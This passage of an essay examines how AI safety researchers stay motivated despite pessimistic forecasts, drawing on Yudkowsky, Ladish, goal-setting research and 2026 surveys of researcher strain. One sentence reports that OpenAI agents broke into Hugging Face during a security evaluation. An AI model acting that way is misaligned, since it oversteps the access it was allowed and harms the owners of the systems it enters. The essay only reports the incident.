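Maximizing log odds can also lead to the wrong choice. A commenter described a hypothetical plan that is equally likely to leave the chance of survival at 0.1% or at 1%. The overall chance is 0.55%, better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the plan's average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximized average log odds would reject it and make survival less likely. Yudkowsky replied that probability matters in the long run. He meant log odds as a guide to short-term choices while the chance is tiny and people expect more opportunities to improve it. Similarly, a gambler who expects to place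 many more bets avoids staking everything on one.

Changing the unit does not make one person's contribution bigger. The researcher whose career raises the chance of success from 10% to 10.01% adds about 0.0016 bits. If a hundredth of a percentage point didn't motivate her, 0.0016 bits probably won't either. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem when he said that anyone who earns humanity one point earns a hundred for themselves. This appeals to her pride in having done her part, a motive that Bandura also described.

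### Yudkowsky's account of his own effort

Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be about 50%. He said he had borrowed against his future to do it and burned himself out to some degree, a deliberate choice he did not regret. When he wrote the post, he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

Atkinson's theory predicts this, and a person would also do it if he simply worked hardest when work most improved the odds of survival. Yudkowsky gave the second explanation, saying that times when the curve is steeper matter more. But he was also tired. Someone who has burned out may slow down even if the odds haven't changed, so we can't separate the effect of the odds from that of exhaustion in his case.

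If the same work adds as many bits at a 1% chance of success as at a 50% chance, a person who cared only about bits would work equally hard at both. Yudkowsky instead adjusted his effort to the probability, and used dignity as a reason not to stop altogether. His proposal is therefore mostly about persistence, and it leaves room for working less intensely when the odds are poor.

### Playing for the cards that could still win

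In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's forecast for the sake of argument, along with the aim of maximizing log odds, but objected to the mindset, which he found depressing. His alternative came from a discussion with two friends about Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which a losing player's *outs* are the draws that could still win the game.

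Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards. She can use her resources on defense and lose more respectably, or save them so she can play one of those cards if she draws it. A good player saves them because that gives her a 5% chance of winning instead of none, even though she will probably lose and the defeat may look worse.

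In AI safety, Ladish wrote, playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, whether they were alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between developers. He thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name. Thinking of it this way let him keep imagining a wonderful future, which helped him get up in the morning, while admitting that such a future probably wouldn't happen.

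Yudkowsky had advised readers not to get their hopes up. Ladish kept hoping but did not raise his estimate of the odds. In Oettingen's work, people who merely enjoyed fantasies about success tended to do worse, which gives some reason for caution about such hope. A researcher who also thinks about the obstacles is doing something closer to mental contrasting, and the evidence on how that affects pessimists is mixed.

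### Whether "dignity" sounds like giving up

When Ladish searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. In ordinary use, he argued, the phrase means accepting death and no longer fighting it. Yudkowsky had tried to rule this meaning out. In his post, he imagines someone asking whether dignity means accepting certain death instead of fighting a hopeless battle, and he dismisses the idea because giving up would not raise anyone's log odds.

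Defining a phrase may not change how it makes people feel. One reader of Ladish's post understood Yudkowsky to mean the dignity of a soldier who fights to the end, but still thought the slogan was bad and that "die fighting with dignity" would be slightly better. Another reader suggested "die with honor". When somebody on another forum found the word upsetting, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI acknowledged that a phrase could motivate one group and discourage another, and suggested that somebody explain how to make a web browser replace the word with something sillier.

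Even the image of a dying patient can suggest either giving up or continuing to try. To Ladish it suggested someone peaceful who had stopped fighting. In a June podcast episode hosted by Rodriguez (2026), guest Spencer Greenberg, who co-wrote a book of psychological techniques, recommended imitating a patient who is probably terminal, accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Greenberg uses "acceptance" to mean no longer rebelling mentally against the facts, so that one can act on them.

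Another objection, which applies whatever the strategy is called, is that people who aim only to improve the odds may settle for too little. An alignment researcher compared them to someone whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. He thought that person would be more likely to find a plan that works by looking for a way to get her out than by looking for a respectable attempt at the door. Yudkowsky had once warned that people who set out only to do their best can easily convince themselves they have done it. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* concedes that the strategy resembles this but argues that lowering the goal distorts decisions less than false hope would.

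### Outs that nobody can count

A card player knows what is in her deck, but several readers of Ladish's post objected that people working on AI risk do not know what their outs are, and may be wrong about the ones they think they have. Someone who is sure that the only hope is to delay AI might try something drastic to gain time and ruin other chances she never noticed. One reader suggested that anyone who adopts the framing should first imagine someone screaming at them, for as long as it takes, that they will never know all their outs.

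Another reader pointed out that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they look. A player who wrongly thinks she is about to lose would do better with ordinary, sensible moves than with a desperate gamble. A third reader doubted that the strategy would work for a whole field, because a hundred people each playing for a different out, with no shared leadership, could easily get in one another's way.

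Ladish replied that finding outs is no harder than finding ways to gain dignity, because both require knowing what would help. He admitted he did not know of any outs, but he was working on things they might require and hoped someone would find good ones. He was more worried about a shortage of good plans than about dangerous ones, and thought people drawn to rash plans are usually bad at carrying them out.

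One of his critics agreed that most readers would benefit but thought a few could do more harm than the rest did good, because causing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment. That seems right, but the criticism concerns which plans people choose, and Yudkowsky's framing does not help them choose either. His post addressed the danger separately, by arguing at length that desperate and unethical schemes do not work in practice.

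### Lucky assumptions, and worlds where work can help

People facing poor odds often reason that since everyone is doomed unless some convenient thing is true, they may as well assume that it is. Yudkowsky objected that they rarely stop at one assumption, because each new piece of bad news prompts them to make another. The probabilities multiply, so someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has only a 0.8% chance of being real. If the forecast of doom turns out to be wrong in some other helpful way, she will be in no position to notice.

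Ladish admitted that his framing could encourage this, but he distinguished comfortable assumptions from conditions that any successful plan would have to meet. Suppose avoiding catastrophe requires both a way to detect deceptive AI systems and a law that makes companies use it. A researcher can work on detection while thinking the law will probably never pass. She is pretending only if she starts to expect the law, or if she assumes AI systems will turn out to be honest and stops working on detection.

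Rodriguez described a similar approach in her conversation with Greenberg. She cannot help in worlds where humanity is doomed from the start, or in worlds where AI was never a danger. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed worlds, then acts as if she is in a world where her work could make a difference.

Whether playing to your outs distorts your judgment depends on the decision. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that it is safe whatever anyone does, and a 10% chance that the result depends on people's work. If Rodriguez is choosing between two projects, she can ignore the first two possibilities, because neither project would change anything there. She assumes only that work can matter, which is much weaker than assuming that a favorite plan will succeed. But if she is deciding whether to sacrifice her health or her savings, she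 would bear the loss in all three cases and could do good only in the third. Acting as if the work were certain to matter would then exaggerate the expected benefit tenfold.

Greenberg answered that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, that anyone uncertain has something to act on, and that hope doesn't require high odds. This is a good answer to someone who says the chance is zero, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks that humanity has a 10% chance and that her own work won't change it.

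### How readers reacted

Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments, and readers disagreed about how it affected their motivation. In a popular reply, one reader swore at the framing and predicted that he would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted. Another could not see how the post would make anyone happier or more productive. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail, though he was unsure how large the effect was. That complaint was about the pessimism itself, so a better slogan would not address it.

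Other readers reacted the opposite way. One felt more creative once they stopped needing to believe that a plan would work. Another wrote that expecting to die soon, along with family and friends, made preventing a catastrophe seem more worthwhile than a well-paid job. A third said the post, together with a technical report, had shown them that nobody knew what to do and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

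These reactions are anecdotes, and mostly describe how people felt or what they intended soon after reading the post. Someone who read it, despaired and left the field would have had little reason to comment. Still, the reactions suggest that the same words can affect people in different ways. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* recommends that everyone try the mindset for an hour or two, on the assumption that people who find it harmful will drop it. Someone might learn in that time whether the phrase upsets them, but not whether it would keep them working for years.

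### Evidence on nearer goals

Experiments on goals test this indirectly. Yudkowsky replaced a goal that people will probably never reach with one they can begin to reach now, and Bandura had argued that nearby goals sustain effort better than distant ones. The main evidence is the arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, from *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation* (Bandura and Schunk, 1981).

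The researchers chose 40 children, aged about 7 to 10, a third of whom could not solve any subtraction problems on the first test. They randomly assigned the children to four groups. Three groups taught themselves from a 42-page set of problems over up to seven half-hour sessions. An experimenter suggested that one group aim for six pages a session and that another finish all 42 pages by the end. Both goals required the same work, since seven sessions of six pages make 42. The experimenter told the third group only to do as many pages as they could, and the fourth group received no materials. The researchers tested everyone after four sessions.

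| | Six pages a session | All 42 pages | No goal | No materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the material completed | 74% | 55% | 53% | – |
| Change in time spent on hard problems | +90% | +22% | +39% | −27% |
| Share who later chose to do subtraction | 90% | About 40% | About 40% | About 40% |

The evidence on effort is weaker than the percentages suggest. The three groups that used the materials did not differ significantly in how long they persisted on hard problems. The difference in pages completed between the near-goal and distant-goal groups also fell just short of significance. With about ten children in each group, only large differences would have been significant.

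Adults may gain less from such advice. Bandura and Schunk point out that people with a distant goal tend to break it into daily steps by themselves. The children in their study couldn't do this because they had not yet learned division. An AI safety researcher can, and she probably already has a list of tasks for the week.

Six pages was a useful goal partly because a child could see when she had finished them. Progress in dignity is also harder to judge, since no one can see the log odds of survival rise, and two experts may disagree about whether a project raised them at all. A goal such as finishing a test of a monitoring tool by Friday is much more like the children's goal. Yudkowsky's framing might give a researcher a reason to care about the test, but she would learn more about her progress from the deadline. Progress toward an out is hard to judge too, because an out may take years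 to find and longer to confirm.

### Plans for when to act

A person can believe in a goal and still fail to start. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes goals from *implementation intentions*. A goal is the result someone wants, while an implementation intention is an if-then plan for when, where and how she will act (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011). For example, "I want to make AI safer" is a goal, and "If I catch myself thinking that this is hopeless, I will write down the next experiment and set it up" is an implementation intention.

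Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, describe two ways such plans seem to work. People notice the chosen cue more readily, and they link it so closely to the action that they begin almost automatically. The cue can be a thought or feeling as well as an event, so a pessimist could plan to start when she feels discouraged.

Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a review of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which the plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. Later estimates are usually lower. Breitwieser and Reinelt report a combined figure of 0.54 from earlier reviews, most of them about adults, and found 0.31 in their own review of 42 studies of children. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites health research in which the effects also varied with the measure,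 from 0.14 to 0.37 for objective measures of behavior and from 0.19 to 0.77 for participants' own reports.

These plans address a different problem from the one that concerned Yudkowsky and Ladish. According to *The Best Laid Plans*, they help people start a planned action more efficiently but do not make them want the goal more. A researcher who sees no point in her work would need a reason to continue before a plan could help her. If she has a reason but spends her mornings reading bad news about AI instead of working, a plan might help her more than either slogan.

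If-then plans could also keep someone using a method that isn't working, which is a particular danger for anyone who has mistaken a dead end for an out. *You have to let go sometimes* describes research by Henderson and colleagues in which people planned to reconsider their strategy whenever they received bad feedback. They then considered their progress when deciding whether to switch. A researcher could plan that if two experiments in a row fail, she will ask a colleague whether the method suits the problem.

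## What the research predicts about AI safety researchers, and what surveys show

Psychologists developed their theories of effort mostly by studying students, patients and animals, but each theory also makes predictions about people who work on AI safety. The table shows when the theories predict that a researcher with a high p(doom) will keep working and when they predict that she will work less or stop.

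| Line of research | She keeps working if | She slackens or stops if | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson's formula | Her odds of success are close to even | Her odds are very low | The odds themselves |
| Expectancy-value theory | Her work changes the odds enough, given the stakes | Her work changes almost nothing | Control |
| Brehm's theory of effort | Success seems possible but takes hard work | Success seems impossible, or doesn't depend on how hard she works | Control |
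| Carver and Scheier's control theory | She can see herself getting closer | Setbacks convince her that she won't get there | Feedback |
| Defensive pessimism | She has usually succeeded and can list what might go wrong | She has usually failed, or fears something too vague to plan for | Past success, nameable dangers |
| Learned helplessness | She has seen her actions make a difference | She believes that nothing she does matters | Control, feedback |
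| Self-efficacy | She trusts her abilities, though she may turn to protest or policy if good work brings no results | She doubts her abilities | Past success |
| Fear appeals | She trusts some response to the danger | She sees no response that works, so she tries to control her fear instead | Control |
| Near and distant goals | She has goals she can reach this week | Her only goal is years away | Time horizon |

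AI safety has some of the features that sustain effort and lacks others. A researcher gets feedback on her experiments but not on whether she has made a catastrophe less likely, and she can plan for only some of the dangers. She also has no clear deadline. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AI with roughly human-level abilities was nine years, but one researcher estimated 52 years.

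### Why p(doom) alone predicts little

Atkinson's row is the only one in the table where the odds alone decide the result. Suppose two researchers both put p(doom) at 80%. One tests models for an AI company, which has fixed three faults she found this year. The other writes treaty proposals that no government has answered. The other rows predict that the first researcher will probably keep going and that the second may give up.

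Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but only Coxon resigned. Their jobs help explain the difference. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic looking for a more cautious approach, then quit the industry. Pre-training makes AI more capable, so if Coxon thought his work was making a catastrophe more likely, expectancy-value theory would favor quitting. Hubinger works on alignment, so the same theory could favor staying.

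Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts argued that the AI incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. That response focuses on dangers people can name and act on.

Trust in an employer may affect decisions to leave more than p(doom) does. In October 2026, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), argues that these people had known about the risks all along, and even joined because of them. In its account, they left after losing trust in the companies and their leaders, who listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. Some went into independent auditing or public advocacy, which is roughly what Bandura expected of capable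 people whose work brings no results. But eight people chosen by a magazine can't show what is typical, and they gave varied reasons, including objections to military work.

Surveys also don't show whether people with a higher p(doom) work longer hours, produce more or leave sooner. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked about risks, timelines and priorities, but not about effort. Field found that 78% of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Field linked concern to familiarity with such ideas rather than to effort. In 2026, Greenberg's team surveyed people about strain, but the published results don't break down the answers by p(doom).

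### Defensive pessimists or realistic ones

An AI safety researcher can be a defensive pessimist about her projects without being one about her field. Suppose she has published six papers and still expects reviewers to reject the seventh. If she thinks through their likely objections and answers them in advance, she is using defensive pessimism. She might also think that the field will probably fail because AI's abilities are growing faster than methods for controlling them. That forecast isn't defensive pessimism, because her six papers don't contradict it.

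MIRI's leaders come closer to realistic pessimism. In December 2020 they wrote that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Three years later they thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent extinction. MIRI also argued that most alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or were assuming those difficulties away. If that is right, even a long list of published papers is weak evidence of progress, though a researcher who disagrees could count the same papers as successes.

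The experiments on defensive pessimism excluded people with poor track records, so they can't show whether a researcher will stay in a field she has good reason to think is failing.

In Greenberg's survey, 60% of respondents reported imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's position. They had low expectations despite having won the job, which is one part of defensive pessimism. The other part is planning for specific problems, and the published results don't show how many respondents did that.

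Worry without a plan seems common in the field. Rodriguez and Greenberg discuss people who constantly check for news about AI models and regulation. Greenberg compares them to a friend who flies regularly but is still afraid of it. The friend keeps checking the weather and cancels if the forecast is doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who constantly check. Norem's anxious traveler, Sarah, can stop worrying about her suitcase once she has packed spare clothes, but someone who reads about every new AI model never reaches such a point. Rodriguez points out that flying really is safe, whereas AI may not be, but adds that following every update doesn't make anyone safer.

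### What the 2026 survey found

Greenberg's team ran its survey for the June 2026 podcast episode. The transcript comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. Respondents worked on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes, including building the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The number varied because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

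Respondents chose from a list of psychological difficulties, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, which Greenberg's team treated as one item because the two often occur together. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Still, 52% said the difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

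These people seem to have more trouble stopping work than starting it. One wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the need in the world is effectively unlimited. Defensive pessimism seems to suit tasks with a definite end, which this work doesn't have. Another respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination. Someone like that might score high on intensity one month and low the next, and the swings could eventually lead them to quit. The survey didn't follow respondents to see whether those considering leaving actually left.

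The percentages are rough. Even with a random sample of this size, the 45% could easily be off by 9 to 13 percentage points. The sample also wasn't random, and people who find their work distressing may have been more eager to answer questions about distress.

A widely read post on an effective altruism forum presented the results as evidence about people in AI safety. A footnote acknowledged that the survey also covered other causes, and that the writer had assumed without checking that AI safety workers were similar. If half the respondents worked on AI safety, the 29% reporting hopelessness or depression overall would be compatible with any rate from 0% to 58% among them. People who work on animal welfare face suffering that is already happening, so they can be distressed without expecting to fail.

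The post also estimated that mental health problems reduce the AI safety workforce's output by 6% to 7%. An AI model produced this figure, and the writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning, so the figure is little more than a guess. One reader objected that believing the stakes are high leads people to change careers and work hard, and also makes them anxious. If so, the most strained people may also be the most driven, and comparing their output with that of calmer colleagues would understate the harm strain does.

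Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work on the problem. A couple complained that the survey hadn't let them say the work had improved their mental health, and one said the work had largely resolved their hopelessness. In Rodriguez's summary, agency is more bearable than passive dread. Greenberg relates this to behavioral activation, a treatment in which depressed people schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and rate it afterward. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted.

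These reports fit the theory that experiences of control protect against passivity, but other explanations are possible. The first shock of learning about AI risk might fade with time, whether or not a person starts working on it. People who became more anxious after starting may have left before the survey. Behavioral activation uses activities such as seeing friends, which can be enjoyable whatever happens to the world, so it may not help someone who thinks her research is futile in the same way.

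### Fear of catastrophe or an insecure job

The strain may have little to do with the end of the world. In the comments under the forum post, Bene argued that AI safety may have reproduced an ordinary high-pressure workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. The idea that people suffer because their work is so important is flattering, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. An AI model found the figures for comparison:

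| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had such thoughts |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
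| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The surveys asked different questions, so their similar figures don't necessarily mean similar distress. People can tick "hopelessness or depression" on a list with much milder symptoms than they would need to reach a clinical threshold on a questionnaire. Greenberg said that very few of his respondents had a clinical disorder, so the academics may be worse off. The 2026 survey also had no comparison group of its own, so it can't show whether fear of catastrophe adds anything to the ordinary strain of ambitious work.

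Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety is well funded by comparison. If AI safety workers are just as strained as academics, the subject itself may be the cause. The commenter thought years of working on catastrophic risks could cause something like the trauma therapists develop from hearing about their patients' experiences.

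Bene answered that AI safety jobs are less secure than this assumes. People who run training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time, which is a lot for a field with roughly 1,100 full-time staff. MATS, a leading program, recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. When it followed up with 18 fellows five months after they had finished an extended stay, about a third were doing independent research and three (17%) were unemployed. A group of 18 is too small to describe the field, but the other figures suggest that AI safety shares some of academia's employment problems.

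*우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean account of a *Financial Times* report, describes strain at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Several staff took leave for mental health reasons or had professional counseling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before new releases and alarm at how fast AI was improving and spreading. The staff had jobs, so the shortage of posts can't fully explain their distress, but overwork might.

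Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing people with the same p(doom) but different job security, and people with the same job security but a different p(doom). If short contracts cause most of the strain, longer contracts would probably keep more people in the field than a better way of thinking about poor odds would.

### What therapists and others report

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They said many patients were excited at first because they had learned something important and found a chance to help. Later, some lived in a constant low-level state of emergency. Over time, chronic stress turned into burnout, often in cycles of intense work and exhaustion. Some became hopeless or nihilistic as they realized the problem was harder than they had thought.

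This resembles Wortman and Brehm's theory that people who lose control first try harder and then give up. But the therapists were describing tendencies across many patients. People who cope well have less reason to see a therapist, and many who cope badly don't see one either. A coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years reported only about a dozen inquiries from them outside conferences.

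A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published several cases, changing the details to protect patients. In one, an engineer quit a startup that was trying to slow aging, because he thought AI would soon either kill everyone or solve aging anyway. He had also begun to wonder whether it was worth flossing his teeth. His beliefs about AI made work on other problems seem pointless, and such beliefs could push someone toward AI safety as easily as toward despair. In another case, a recent graduate applied to several AI safety organizations and was rejected by all of them. He took a job elsewhere because he had to pay his bills, and his p(doom) had little to do with that decision.

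A third patient felt powerless against AI, and her previous therapist had made her more anxious by treating her fear as irrational. Greenberg warns against a similar mistake. Cognitive behavioral therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a fear, such as the fear that a friend who hasn't replied no longer likes them. That can help when the fear is exaggerated, but someone who has spent years studying the arguments about AI has already weighed the evidence and may still conclude that the danger is real.

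Another forum writer argued that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope rather than overwork, so a few months off won't cure them. Greenberg's survey gives some reason to doubt that lack of hope is the usual cause. In it, 59% reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression. If the same people answered both items, at least half of those who reported burnout did not report hopelessness or depression. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as burnout, and not all of them worked on AI safety.

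The writer offers two checks for telling whether hopelessness is causing a person's depression or the other way around. The first is whether the person also feels hopeless about plans unrelated to AI. If so, depression is the more likely cause. The second is timing. Someone who has expected AI safety to fail for ten years but became depressed only last winter should look for something that changed then.

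These checks are sensible but not conclusive. Depression can affect a person's memory of how hopeful she used to be, so old messages or a diary would be better evidence. Hopelessness and depression can also feed each other. The writer adds that if a person concludes, on reflection, that her work is too unlikely to help, she should stop doing it, and that trying to restore her hope would then be a mistake.

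Treatment might help people get more work done as well as feel better. An organization that runs peer-support groups for effective altruists estimates, based on its earlier groups, that participants might gain four to eight productive hours a week. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved somewhat without it.

A 2026 forum post on psychological help for AI safety workers describes three problems: stress, defeatism, and carrying on as if nothing unusual were happening. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Afterward, according to the post, some people began saying that "we are in the endgame". The writer thought this feeling was still rare but would spread as incidents got worse, and worried that desperate people might do serious damage.

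The writer hadn't done a study, so the post can't show how common any of these moods is. It does suggest that people who hear the same bad news can respond by overworking, giving up or barely reacting. Witte's model of fear appeals would explain the defeatism as the result of people learning about a danger without learning of a response they trusted.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI responded to its pessimism by changing its work. Around the end of 2023, its chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. It thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any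 other plan it knew of.

MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their p(doom). MIRI was seeing signs of progress from its outreach that it had not seen from its research.

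MIRI still called the situation bleak, though a little less so than a year earlier. Its opinion of which work could help had changed much more than its opinion of humanity's chances. Riddell and colleagues would count this change in work as a new route to the same larger goal. MIRI had changed course several times before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment in about 2003, then spent several years building communities interested in existential risk before starting new research programs in 2013 and 2017.

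This case shows an organization persisting, which can happen even if some of its members lose heart and others replace them. MIRI's members also disagreed about the new plan. One colleague wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years. A reader wondered whether people hired for technical skills could do policy work, which is a question about self-efficacy. MIRI also kept doing research and planned to expand its research team. Its leaders had found new grounds for hope in policy, so the case doesn't show what they would have done if they had found none.

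### The people who gave up

Surveys and therapists mostly miss people who have given up on AI safety. Suppose 100 people join the field, half with a p(doom) of 20% and half with a p(doom) of 80%. Within three years, 10 of the less worried people and 30 of the more worried people become discouraged and leave. A survey of the field could reach the remaining 40 less worried people and 20 more worried people, and might find that both groups work equally hard. It would not show that the more worried people had been three times as likely to quit.

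This effect, known as *survivorship bias*, can make pessimists look more resilient than they are. Pessimists can also look persistent because people who decide that AI isn't very dangerous have less reason to stay. Their departures would raise the average p(doom) among those who remain, even if poor odds discourage people.

People who never enter the field are even harder to find, and not all of them were discouraged by the odds. Some, like the graduate every organization rejected, wanted to join but couldn't.

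MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows still work in AI safety, but that figure alone doesn't show why the others left or what their p(doom) was. Bene suspects that many of those who remain are moving between temporary positions.

To find out how expecting failure affects effort, researchers would need to survey people before they choose a career and follow them for several years, including those who leave the field. They would have to ask separately about p(doom), marginal effect, control and self-efficacy, and record who applied for jobs, how many hours they worked and when they left. They would also need to record job security and income, since a pessimist whose fellowship has ended may leave because she can't afford to stay.
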